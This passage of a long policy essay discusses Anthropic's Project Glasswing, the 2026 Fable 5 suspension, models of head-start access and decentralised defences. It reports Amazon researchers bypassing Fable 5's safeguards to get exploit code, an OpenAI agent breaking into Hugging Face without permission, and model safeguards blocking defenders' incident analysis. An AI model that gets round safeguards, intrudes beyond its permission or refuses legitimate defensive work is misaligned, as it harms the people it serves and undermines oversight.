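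OpenAI gave more people access. Its trusted-access programme offers qualified defenders different levels of access to GPT-5.4-Cyber, a model with enhanced computer security abilities (Ee and Kraprayoon, 2026, *Beyond Glasswing*). The US government later asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners, according to Sobhan (2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*). In September OpenAI limited access to the cyber abilities of GPT-6 Astra. On 6 October Anthropic also adopted levels of access, launching a three-tier programme that security professionals can apply to join. It said Glasswing members would move into one of the tiers.

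### What the head start achieved

The partners found flaws quickly. By 22 May they had found more than 10,000 serious ones, according to an update to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). Cloudflare, whose network carries traffic for many websites, found 2,000 bugs in its own systems, 400 of them serious. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser, more than ten times as many as an older Claude model had helped it find in an earlier version. Anthropic did not say how many of the 10,000 flaws the partners had repaired in total.

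The best public figures are for open-source software, which Anthropic scanned itself. Openwall (2026) recorded the count on 22 May, and Anthropic (2026) published the latest one on 2 November:

| | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Projects with reported flaws | 281 | 680 |
| Flaws reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Known repairs | 97 | 629 |
| Share repaired | 6% | 12% |
| Reported, with no known repair | 1,499 | 4,458 |

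The backlog of unrepaired flaws tripled, even though the share repaired doubled. Over those 164 days, Anthropic reported about 21 flaws a day and learned of about three repairs a day. If it stopped reporting now and repairs continued at that pace, maintainers would need nearly four years to clear the backlog.

The true backlog may be smaller. Some of the 3,225 reports that Anthropic sent without an outside check may describe flaws that do not exist, and maintainers sometimes repair a program without announcing it. But the number of repairs overstates what the scheme achieved. Anthropic counts a repair as soon as a maintainer releases it, even if few users have installed it. The security company VulnCheck also found several repairs that seem to be older than Anthropic's reports, so someone else probably found those flaws first.

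Most of the delay comes from the human work that follows a discovery. Outside security firms check many of the flaws before Anthropic reports them, and by November they had reviewed 6,376 of nearly 38,000 candidates. Maintainers then have to write the repairs. Many were already struggling with a flood of poor AI-written bug reports, and some asked Anthropic to slow down. They cannot safely rush, because a careless repair can break systems that depend on the software. Ee and Kraprayoon give the example of a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike that disrupted airports in 2024.

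In June, Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update* (2026) complained that almost none of the flaws had been patched, and that Anthropic expected people to trust it about details it would not release. The first complaint is still largely fair for open-source software. Anthropic partly answers the second by publishing a digital fingerprint of each finding, so anyone can check the details against it once they are public.

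Some companies repaired flaws faster with a weaker model. In three weeks, business customers used Claude Opus 4.7, which was already on general sale, to fix more than 2,100 flaws. Anthropic explains that these companies were fixing their own code, whereas open-source repairs usually depend on volunteers. More people to make repairs might therefore have protected open-source users better than a stronger model did. Anthropic donated only a twenty-fifth as much money to open-source groups as the free use it offered was worth.

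For the partners' own products, this is fairly good evidence for premise 4. A company that repairs its operating system to protect its own business also protects everyone who installs the repair. Self-interest is enough to get those products repaired, but not a free program that thousands of companies use and none of them owns. Nobody knows how many attacks the scheme prevented, since that depends on what attackers would have done with the model.

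### Who got early access

Most of the first partners were large American companies that already had strong security teams. Ee and Kraprayoon contrast them with hospitals, utilities and port authorities, which often run critical systems but spend too little on protecting them. These organisations used to be fairly safe because skilled attackers were scarce and had more attractive targets. If AI makes attacks cheap, attackers can target these organisations as well.

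On 2 June Anthropic announced it would add about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, including some in power, water and healthcare. It estimated that a major attack on most of its partners could affect more than 100 million people. It also said that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced tools. By then it had roughly 200 partners, at most about a thousandth of that number.

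Organisations outside the scheme still benefit when they use a partner's software. But a hospital has to install each repair without interrupting patient care, and may have nobody with the time or skill to do it. Access to Mythos would not have solved that problem. Ee and Kraprayoon therefore want governments to decide which organisations need help first, pay for tools that suit them and send engineers to install them.

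### Eighteen days in June

The US government soon also took on a role in deciding who got early access. On 2 June President Trump signed an executive order on advanced AI, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). It provides for a voluntary arrangement under which developers can give the government access to a powerful model for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get it. The government would also help choose those partners. A new clearinghouse would look for software flaws and coordinate repairs. The order says that its section on new models does not authorise the government to require a licence to release them.

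On 9 June Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public. It has the same underlying model as Mythos 5, which Anthropic gave to selected partners with fewer safeguards. In Fable 5, smaller AI systems called classifiers look for and block dangerous requests, such as requests for help with hacking. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) pointed out that less than three months earlier, Anthropic had considered no existing safeguards sufficient. Only a week before the release, on 2 June, Anthropic had written that neither it nor, as far as it knew, any other developer had yet developed strong enough safeguards.

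Anthropic may simply have finished work on the safeguards that week. It had doubled the staff working on them, and testers inside and outside the company, including the UK's AI Security Institute, had spent thousands of hours trying to defeat them. None had found a method that worked across a wide range of hacking tasks. But Anthropic itself decided that the safeguards were good enough, and it was also selling the model.

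On 12 June, the US government ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, even those who lived in the United States or worked for Anthropic. The company could not reliably check its users' nationality, so it switched off both models for everyone. The law firm Greenberg Traurig called the order an escalation in the American use of export controls in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*.

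The government's letter did not give details of the security concern. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), researchers at Amazon had found a way to get past Fable 5's safeguards and make it identify several software flaws. For one flaw, it also wrote code showing how to exploit it. InfoQ (2026) cites press reports that Amazon's security team took the finding to the White House. Amazon's cloud business was one of the Glasswing partners.

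Anthropic tested other models and found that several weaker ones could identify the same flaws, and that every model it tried, including Kimi K2.7 from a Chinese developer, could write the same code. If those tests are right, the order could not have kept this ability from China. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) argued that applying the same standard to everyone would "essentially halt all new model deployments". The company accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wanted a transparent and fair legal process.

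On 26 June the government allowed some US organisations to use Mythos 5 again. Four days later it withdrew the controls altogether, in a letter quoted by Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked Amazon's method more than 99 per cent of the time, though it also blocked more harmless requests from programmers. The company promised the government expanded early access to future models and their safeguards. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, calls the result a fragile truce.

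The order also hurt the people the restrictions were meant to help. American defenders lost access to Mythos 5 for at least two weeks, and foreign defenders lost it for longer. A real protector that withheld a technology from everyone else could make the same mistake, and those it cut off might have no comparable model to use instead.

### When does a head start help defenders?

Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, offers a mathematical model of this question. It has three groups of people:

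- sophisticated adversaries, such as states and organised criminals, who can steal a withheld model, copy its abilities or use a foreign one;
- opportunistic adversaries, who lack those options and act mainly when a model is easy to get;
- defenders, meaning the many separate organisations and maintainers that protect software.

The developer has four choices: keep control of the model, publish its parameters after giving selected defenders a head start, publish them immediately with safeguards, or publish them with almost no safeguards. Sophisticated adversaries can remove the safeguards from a published model, but the safeguards still deter some opportunists.

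While the developer withholds the model, the other groups look for a substitute. A group that finds one at a rate of λ per year waits 1/λ years on average, and the chance that it still has none after t years is e^(−λt). In Commey's baseline, the average wait is 1.05 years for sophisticated adversaries and 1.43 years for defenders. The first proposition is that withholding gives these adversaries more time with access than defenders, with earlier time weighted more heavily, if and only if the adversaries find substitutes faster.

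The second proposition is that publication most helps those who are least likely to find a substitute on their own. In the baseline, sophisticated adversaries have a 39 per cent chance of still having no substitute after one year, and defenders have a 50 per cent chance. Publication therefore helps defenders more than sophisticated adversaries, provided that the model is equally useful to both. Opportunists have almost no other way to get the ability, so they owe nearly all of it to publication.

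This matters for the unilateral defence argument, which is mainly about large numbers of weak attackers. Withholding a model may do little to slow a hostile state, but it can stop a lone attacker until someone publishes a comparable open-weight model. That may take only a few months.

The third proposition is that the case for publication gets stronger as sophisticated adversaries find substitutes faster. There may be a threshold rate above which publication is better than control, but if opportunistic misuse is bad enough, control is always better. The fourth is that this threshold usually falls when independent defenders add more protection, because they achieve more with a published model.

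The fifth proposition gives the chance that a head start works. Let μ be the rate at which selected defenders get protection into place, λ the rate at which sophisticated adversaries find a substitute, and τ the length of the head start in years. The chance that a defender is protected before the adversaries have a substitute and before the head start ends is

μ/(μ + λ) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ)τ)).

| Defender's average time to protection | Adversaries' average time to a substitute | Length of head start | Chance that it works |
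|---|---|---|---|
| 4.8 months | 12.6 months | 6 months | 60% |
| 4.8 months | 12.6 months | 12 months | 70% |
| 12 months | 8 months | 12 months | 37% |
| 24 months | 3 months | 12 months | 11% |
| 24 months | 3 months | unlimited | 11% |

The first two rows use baseline rates from Commey's paper, the middle row uses invented figures, and the last two use the paper's example of slow defenders. When defenders are slow and adversaries fast, extending the head start achieves almost nothing, and faster repairs would help much more.

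The formula describes a single representative defender, but the weakest-link problem applies here too, because many defenders have to finish in time. If 100 of them worked independently at the baseline speed, there would be only about a 15 per cent chance that all of them would be protected before the adversaries found a substitute, even with an unlimited head start.

Commey also compares the four choices by their total benefits and harms. In the baseline case, the best choice is a head start of 1.72 years, which is slightly better than immediate publication with safeguards. A head start tends to be best when opportunistic misuse is a serious danger but defenders in general will eventually need the model too. Keeping control is best when misuse is severe and sophisticated adversaries are slow to find substitutes. When misuse is moderate, immediate publication with safeguards is best.

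These results depend heavily on invented inputs. Across 2,048 combinations of them, publication with safeguards was best in 44 per cent of cases, a head start in 31 per cent and control in 18 per cent. Control was best in only 8 per cent of cases when the range of inputs was narrower, and in 32 per cent when it was wider. Commey warns that none of these shares is a probability, and lists six quantities that nobody has measured, including how long sophisticated adversaries need to find a substitute and how long defenders take to turn access into protection.

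Glasswing offers some evidence of how slow defenders can be. By Anthropic's forecast of 6 to 12 months, rivals should have similar models between December 2026 and June 2027. By June 2027, at the pace so far, maintainers will have fixed only about a quarter of the open-source flaws already on the list. Many users will not have installed those fixes, and the list will probably have grown. The partners' own software may be in much better condition.

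Safeguards can also delay defenders in an emergency. In July 2026 Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, disclosed that an autonomous AI agent had broken into its systems. Its staff asked commercial AI models to analyse the intruder's recorded actions, but the models' safeguards blocked the requests because the records contained real attack commands. The staff finished the analysis with GLM 5.2, a model they ran on their own equipment. The intruder was OpenAI's. It was among the developers' own agents that reached outside systems without permission in 2026, so a protector can also be a source of danger.

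### Who chooses whom to protect?

The Stimson Center's *We Can’t Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026) objects that restriction lets a few companies and government agencies decide who may use powerful AI and what answers it gives. Anthropic chose the first Glasswing partners, though nobody had elected it. When Fable 5 came out, Anthropic also secretly switched some users to a weaker model if they seemed to be using Fable 5's answers to train their own models. This was a small abuse, but users could not have known about it unless someone told them. Researchers protested, and Anthropic apologised and made the switch visible two days after the release.

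The Stimson Center also argues that the June order showed other countries that the United States can withdraw its AI at will. Some may turn to Chinese models. Constellation Research's *Anthropic starts to restore Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* draws a similar lesson for businesses and suggests that they consider open models they can own. If enough customers switch, the gatekeeper will have fewer people to protect and less control over what they use. The order followed a public dispute over the military use of Claude, so some suspected that the government was punishing Anthropic. This is unproven, but the government could have used the same power to do so.

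Having several gatekeepers limited the damage. Amazon could take its concern about Anthropic's safeguards to the government, Anthropic could criticise the government in public, and customers could use other companies' models in the meantime. People who depended on a single protector would have none of these options. The protector's exclusive access would also give its insiders the kind of advantage that Davidson and colleagues fear could help insiders stage a coup.

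The Stimson Center's third objection is that restriction takes money and attention away from making computer systems harder to damage. The Center notes that the Trump administration proposed cutting $700 million from the 2027 budget of the government's cybersecurity agency. The cut is a good reason to worry about resilience, but there is no evidence that restricting Mythos caused it, and Glasswing funded work to find and repair flaws. The objection is stronger against the June order, because Anthropic, Amazon and the government then spent more than two weeks on a bypass that, by Anthropic's account, revealed only what other models could also do.

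Ee and Kraprayoon defend restriction as a way to buy time, and compare it to quarantine. But they warn that the time is easy to waste. China kept Covid-19 out for about two years, then ended its controls while many old people were still unvaccinated, and a wave of deaths followed. Restricting a model could end the same way if hospitals and utilities are no better protected when a similar model becomes widely available.

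The alternatives were also not ready in April. If Anthropic had released Mythos Preview to everyone then, attackers could have used it to find and exploit thousands of flaws before anyone repaired them, and the company had no safeguards it trusted to prevent this. The Stimson Center accepts that temporary restriction may have been right for the first model of its kind, but rejects restriction as a long-term policy. Its disagreement with Ee and Kraprayoon is fairly narrow, because they also want defensive tools to reach far more people before the head start runs out.

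## What could protect people without a single protector?

Several options fall between letting everyone have a destructive technology and giving one power control over it. People can build defences that need no central authority, or restrict a technology for a short time while they prepare. Governments can control a scarce ingredient instead of watching everybody. If the world does need a protector, several parties could share control of it.

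### Defences that people run themselves

In his 2023 essay "My techno-optimism", Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, proposed d/acc, which stands for "decentralized and democratic, differential defensive acceleration". It means speeding up technologies that help defenders more than attackers, and choosing ones that don't give more power to a central authority. According to Fortune (2023), the essay was a response to a manifesto by the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen. Buterin (2025) reviewed the proposal a year later in *d/acc*.

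Buterin thinks these two aims support each other, because people in free societies don't need a strong ruler to keep them safe when defence is easy. If attack is easy, he sees a constant risk of catastrophe, or of a self-appointed protector who stays in charge permanently. He also warns that a central authority can be the source of danger. One of his examples is that research funded by several governments may have caused the Covid-19 pandemic, a claim that scientists still dispute.

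He illustrates d/acc with an imaginary pandemic in 2042. When a new virus appears, scientists publish its genetic sequence and people update their pocket air testers to recognise it. Most carry on as normal, because filters and ventilation already clean the air in most buildings. The outbreak ends within two months, after 60 per cent of people follow advice to wear a mask if the tester detects the virus and to stay at home if they test positive.

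Some invented figures show how this could work. Suppose each infected person would normally infect three others. Filters that halve transmission reduce this to 1.5, so the outbreak still grows. Without filters, if 60 per cent of people follow the advice and become 80 per cent less likely to pass on the virus, the figure is 1.56. Together, the two measures reduce it to 0.78, and the outbreak dies out.

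Containing a pandemic is normally a weakest-link task, but clean air makes each country less dependent on its neighbours. At 0.78 new infections per case, a traveller who brings in the disease starts a chain of only four or five cases on average, including the traveller. Filters also work against airborne diseases that nobody has identified yet, whereas each new pathogen may need its own vaccine. But if each person would normally infect twelve others, the same measures reduce that number only to about three. Filters also do little against diseases that spread by touch or through food, and they would not protect crops or wild animals from mirror bacteria.

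For software, Buterin mentions formal verification and sandboxing. Formal verification mathematically proves that a program does what its specification says. Sandboxing isolates a program so that someone who breaks into it can't reach the rest of the computer, which limits the damage from flaws that nobody has found. Both could ease the problem that slowed Project Glasswing, where people found flaws much faster than maintainers could repair them. But rewriting old software takes years, and an attacker can still trick an employee into revealing a password. D/acc offers much less protection against nuclear weapons, since no household device will stop an explosion.

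Someone also has to pay for these defences. Nielsen notes that markets supply too little protection, since much of it is a public good. He suggests considering a tax on dangerous AI, similar to a carbon tax. Buterin suggests making the owners of equipment liable if an AI system takes it over and uses it to cause a catastrophe, which would give them a strong reason to secure it. This could work well for large companies, but a small hospital might not be able to afford either the security or the damages. A severe enough catastrophe might also leave no courts to enforce liability.

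In *My response to AI 2027*, Buterin (2025) argues that rapid progress in AI would also help defenders. He is replying to a scenario in which people can expect cures for cancer and ageing by 2029, yet an AI system kills everyone. He reasons that a world with such advanced medicine would have much better defences against disease, so a biological attack might well fail. This is a fair criticism of any forecast that gives new powers only to the attacker. However, people would still have to install defences such as air filters in millions of buildings before the attack.

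### Guards that watch one another

Some attacks need an active response, such as shooting down a drone or raiding a laboratory. The Foresight Institute's *Defend Against Physical Threats* proposes "multipolar active shields". An active shield is a network of sensors and machines that automatically detects and stops attacks. It is multipolar if several independent powers each run a part of it and watch one another. If one power misuses its part, the others combine forces to stop it.

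The shield would collect enormous amounts of information, so the Foresight Institute wants the sensors to encrypt it. Software would analyse the encrypted data and reveal something to a person only if it matched a warning sign that everyone had agreed on beforehand. The idea is modelled on a bomb-sniffing dog, which reacts to explosives in a bag but reveals nothing about the other contents.

Monitoring without intruding on people is easiest for nuclear weapons, because ordinary people have no private reason to handle uranium or set off large explosions. Biology is much harder to monitor this way, since dangerous work may take place in a small laboratory with general-purpose equipment. The Foresight Institute concedes that people might even lose the privacy of their homes.

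It is also hard to check that the guards keep the data secret. The other powers can see if one of them fires on a city, but they may never find out if it secretly reads private messages. ThinThread, a prototype built at the US National Security Agency, is a discouraging precedent. It would have kept data on individuals encrypted unless a judge found probable cause to connect them with a serious crime. The agency cancelled it and eventually adopted a system without those protections.

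Like a national missile shield, this one could provoke an attack before it was ready, because each country would fear a rival switching on its part first. The Foresight Institute recommends that everyone deploy the shield at the same time, but admits it has "no simple answer to this problem". It also says it greatly fears that the shield would itself be a permanent military takeover. The United States and China would have to give up considerable military power, and nobody has explained why they would agree. The proposal is useful mainly as a list of what a shared protector would need, and no group of states is close to building one.

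### Using a head start to prepare

All these defences take time to build. In 2025 the policy researcher Helen Toner used the term "adaptation buffer" for the period between the first demonstration of a dangerous AI ability and its spread to many people. This is the capability lag, treated as time to prepare. Toner accepts that the ability will spread, so on her approach a restriction needs to last only until defences are ready, and no authority has to keep the technology from everyone forever.

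Project Glasswing was an attempt to use a buffer that Anthropic expected to last 6 to 12 months. A company can repair much of its own software in that time. But if builders can fit air filters in a tenth of a country's buildings each year, a one-year buffer leaves 90 per cent unprotected. Buffers can also overlap. If a new dangerous ability appears every four months and each takes a year to prepare for, people must work on three sets of defences at once.

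Governments can gain time by preparing before anyone has demonstrated a civilisation-destroying technology. *Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI* (Generous, Cook and Pruet, 2025) proposes that American national laboratories use thousands of AI agents to look for new threats, so that they can warn decision-makers before powerful AI spreads widely. But a laboratory that finds a new weapon also creates a secret that spies can steal. It would be safest for laboratories to look for broad kinds of danger, and for defences against them, without working out how to build the weapons.

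Buterin suggests that governments prepare a way to lengthen the buffer in an emergency by cutting the world's available computing power by 90 to 99 per cent for one or two years. He thinks a year of all-out effort in such a crisis could achieve as much as a hundred years of complacent work. But he accepts that this too is a stopgap, because a laptop can probably do in five years whatever a supercomputer can do now.

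A buffer works best when people know what defence to build and only need time to build it. If nobody can think of a defence, the extra time may produce nothing. Restrictions can also outlast their purpose, since whoever holds the technology during the buffer has an interest in deciding that everyone else is not ready.

### Controlling one ingredient

A chokepoint is a step that anyone making a weapon must go through and that few people control. Fissile material is the chokepoint for nuclear weapons. In biology, one candidate is made-to-order DNA. A company that screens its orders compares each requested sequence with those of known dangerous organisms, and checks who the customer is and why they want it. Customers who order harmless DNA face little more than some paperwork, and people who never order DNA aren't affected. Screening is a form of denial, but a much narrower one than making everyone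 wear a camera.

Screening fails if even one supplier neglects it, and in the MIT study of orders for the 1918 influenza sequence, nearly every supplier filled the order. What suppliers do after refusing an order also matters. Suppose each supplier has a 95 per cent chance of recognising a dangerous order. If suppliers refuse it but tell nobody, a buyer who tries ten of them has a 40 per cent chance of success. If the first supplier to recognise the order calls the police, who then stop the buyer, the chance falls to 5 per cent. Sharing reports may therefore improve security more than making the software slightly more accurate.

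Bostrom would add tighter checks on customers throughout the biotech supply industry, better tracking of important equipment and background checks on staff in certain laboratories. These measures cost little compared with watching the whole population, and each leaves most people alone.

DNA suppliers may not remain a chokepoint, since the Foresight Institute expects that people could soon afford to print DNA at home. Manufacturers could build screening into the machines, but owners might tamper with it. AI also makes screening harder, because a newly designed sequence may not resemble anything on a list of known dangers. Screeners would then have to predict what a sequence does, which is much harder than finding a match.

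Every country with a supplier also has to take part. This is easier than getting every country to monitor its citizens, because there are far fewer companies than people and most companies want to protect their reputations. But these chokepoints do nothing to stop cyberattacks or weapons that need only common materials.

### Several keys instead of one

If no combination of these measures is enough, people could make a protector safer by dividing control of it. Bostrom describes a surveillance system with "structured transparency", which would operate only with permission from several independent parties. Each official would see only the information needed for a particular decision, with names and other details removed where possible. He thinks such a system could be very effective and still somewhat resistant to abuse, but leaves open how likely anyone is to achieve this.

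Nielsen similarly aims for "provably beneficial surveillance", which would suppress catastrophic risks while guaranteeing people at least as much liberty as they have today. By "provable" he means very strong guarantees, some of them mathematical, since nobody can prove a theorem about how officials will behave. He is encouraged that past surveillance systems had little outside oversight, because this suggests that designers have not yet tried some obvious improvements. The fate of ThinThread suggests a less hopeful explanation, that agencies may not want a more private design even when one is available.

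Requiring more keys makes abuse less likely but can also stop the protector from acting when it should. Suppose each keyholder has a 10 per cent chance of agreeing to an abuse of power, and a 10 per cent chance of wrongly refusing to allow a proper use. If they decide independently, different rules give these results:

| Who must agree | Chance that an abuse goes ahead | Chance that a proper use is blocked |
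|---|---|---|
| One keyholder | 10% | 10% |
| Two of three | 2.8% | 2.8% |
| All three | 0.1% | 27% |
| Three of five | 0.9% | 0.9% |
| Four of five | 0.05% | 8% |
| All five | 0.001% | 41% |

Requiring every keyholder to agree almost rules out abuse but often leads to deadlock. Majority rule reduces both dangers, but the figures hold only if the keyholders don't influence one another. If there is a 5 per cent chance that a crisis frightens all of them into the same abuse, no voting rule can bring the risk below 5 per cent. Five generals from one army are therefore much less useful as keyholders than five bodies with different interests, though the second group will also find it harder to agree.

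What happens during a deadlock also matters. If a missile shield needs permission to fire, a deadlock leaves the city undefended. Under Buterin's plan for cutting computing power, a deadlock would instead stop industrial AI chips from running. The chips would contain a component that lets them run only if three major international bodies, at least one with no links to the military, all sign a permit each week. Any one of the three could therefore halt most advanced AI in the world by refusing to sign.

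Giving each body a veto helps if the main fear is that a dangerous project will continue, but it also gives each one great power to obstruct or blackmail. Buterin's plan limits this power by making each permit apply to every chip or none. A body that withheld its signature to hurt a rival would shut down its friends' computers too. The same rule would make it hard for governments to exempt their own armies. The plan covers only industrial hardware, so people could go on using their laptops.

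Shared control is also slow. Keyholders can vote on whether to inspect a laboratory, but they may not have time to vote when a missile is in flight or a hostile program is spreading. For such emergencies, they would have to agree on rules in advance and let machines apply them. They would then need the skill to check the software, because someone who secretly altered it could act without their approval.

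Another possibility is to have several protectors instead of one with several keys. In 2023 the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio proposed a network of publicly accountable laboratories that would develop defences against dangerous AI. If one of them lost control of its AI system or fell under the influence of a would-be dictator, the others could help oppose it. But each laboratory is another place where a thief could steal a powerful model. If each had a 2 per cent chance of a theft in a given year, the chance of at least one theft among ten laboratories would be about 18 per cent.

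Governments could agree to develop the technology slowly and together. Axios' *First look* (2026) describes a July 2026 proposal for a deal between all the major powers, including a "verified slowdown" by the United States and China. Several companies in several countries would continue to build more capable AI, but over perhaps a decade instead of a year. This would reduce the pressure to race and leave no country with sole control. It would also require the United States and China to accept inspections of their most valuable technology, the issue over which the Baruch Plan failed.

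Bostrom warns that a few reluctant countries can delay an international agreement for decades, and that by the time one of them joins, another may have changed its mind. A small group of leading states could agree more quickly. But countries outside the group would have no key, and to them the group might look much like a single protector.

### A cheap weapon with no defence

All these measures would fail against a weapon that is cheap, made from common materials and impossible to defend against. Air filters and software repairs would not stop it, there would be no scarce ingredient to control, and restricting it for a year would only delay the disaster. Dividing the keys to a shield among many people would not help if the shield could not stop the weapon. If one use of the weapon could end civilisation, these measures would not be enough even if they worked against every other weapon.

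Nielsen uses the term "recipes for ruin" for instructions for immense destruction that are simple, easy to carry out and almost impossible to govern. Such recipes could end humanity or at least do catastrophic damage. He doesn't claim to know whether any exist. He finds that some scientists instinctively think they do, some instinctively think they don't, and others would rather not consider the question.

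One argument that no simple technology could destroy the world is that it would already have happened by accident during the Earth's long history. Nielsen answers that natural processes combine matter at random and have produced only a tiny fraction of the possible combinations, whereas a person who understands the science can search in the right place. Expert intuition offers little reassurance either. He recalls that Admiral William Leahy, who had taught physics and chemistry, said the atomic bomb would "never go off".

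These replies show that recipes for ruin are possible, but give no reason to think they are likely. Nielsen also points out, in favour of d/acc, that whether a recipe leads to ruin depends partly on existing defences. Fire is much less dangerous in a city with fire-resistant buildings and a fire brigade, and a pathogen that would cause a pandemic in one population may do little in an immune one. Cleaning indoor air now might make some recipes harmless before anyone discovers them. Bostrom accepts that developing protective technologies first is valuable, but notes that this does not solve the problem if destruction still has the advantage once both sides have the best possible technology.

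The recipe for even a very simple weapon can become public without causing disaster, as long as one ingredient remains hard to get. Nielsen recounts that Ted Taylor, a leading designer of American nuclear weapons, told the writer John McPhee about a crude bomb so simple that he did not want to describe it. A physicist later worked out a design from what Taylor had said in print. No terrorist has used such a bomb, most likely because it needs plutonium.

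A single protector could not intercept an attack with this weapon either. Because the materials are so common, keeping people from getting the weapon would take something like the surveillance of everyone that Bostrom describes. The objection therefore supports only a protector that could do this almost without fail.

Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that such a weapon will appear, and that if it does, the shared defences will certainly fail but a protector will have an even chance of preventing its use. Suppose also that both would deal equally well with every other danger. The protector then raises the chance of survival from 90 to 95 per cent. If permanent tyranny is as bad as destruction, as assumed earlier, the protector is worth having only if its chance of becoming a tyranny is below about 5 per cent. This limit would be higher if the weapon were more likely to appear, or if the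 shared defences did worse than the protector against ordinary weapons.

The United States is closer to being a dominant military power than any other country, and it does not seem to have an answer either. In a paper for Los Alamos National Laboratory, which designed the first atomic bombs, Generous and colleagues say they "have not found a satisfactory way" to respond to "extreme democratization", meaning that a great many people gain the ability to create powerful threats. They consider stockpiling rapid countermeasures, putting safeguards on AI models and trying harder to stop people from acquiring weapons.

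Generous and colleagues doubt that any of this will be enough. Governments have been very reluctant to spend money on protection against threats that may never materialise. Safeguards on AI models are brittle, open models are not far behind the best commercial ones, and the United States cannot control what other countries release. In November 2025, they wrote that AI did not yet seem to let individuals or small groups seriously threaten the survival of society. They warned that this might reflect the technology of the time rather than a lasting limit on how cheaply people could cause harm on that scale.
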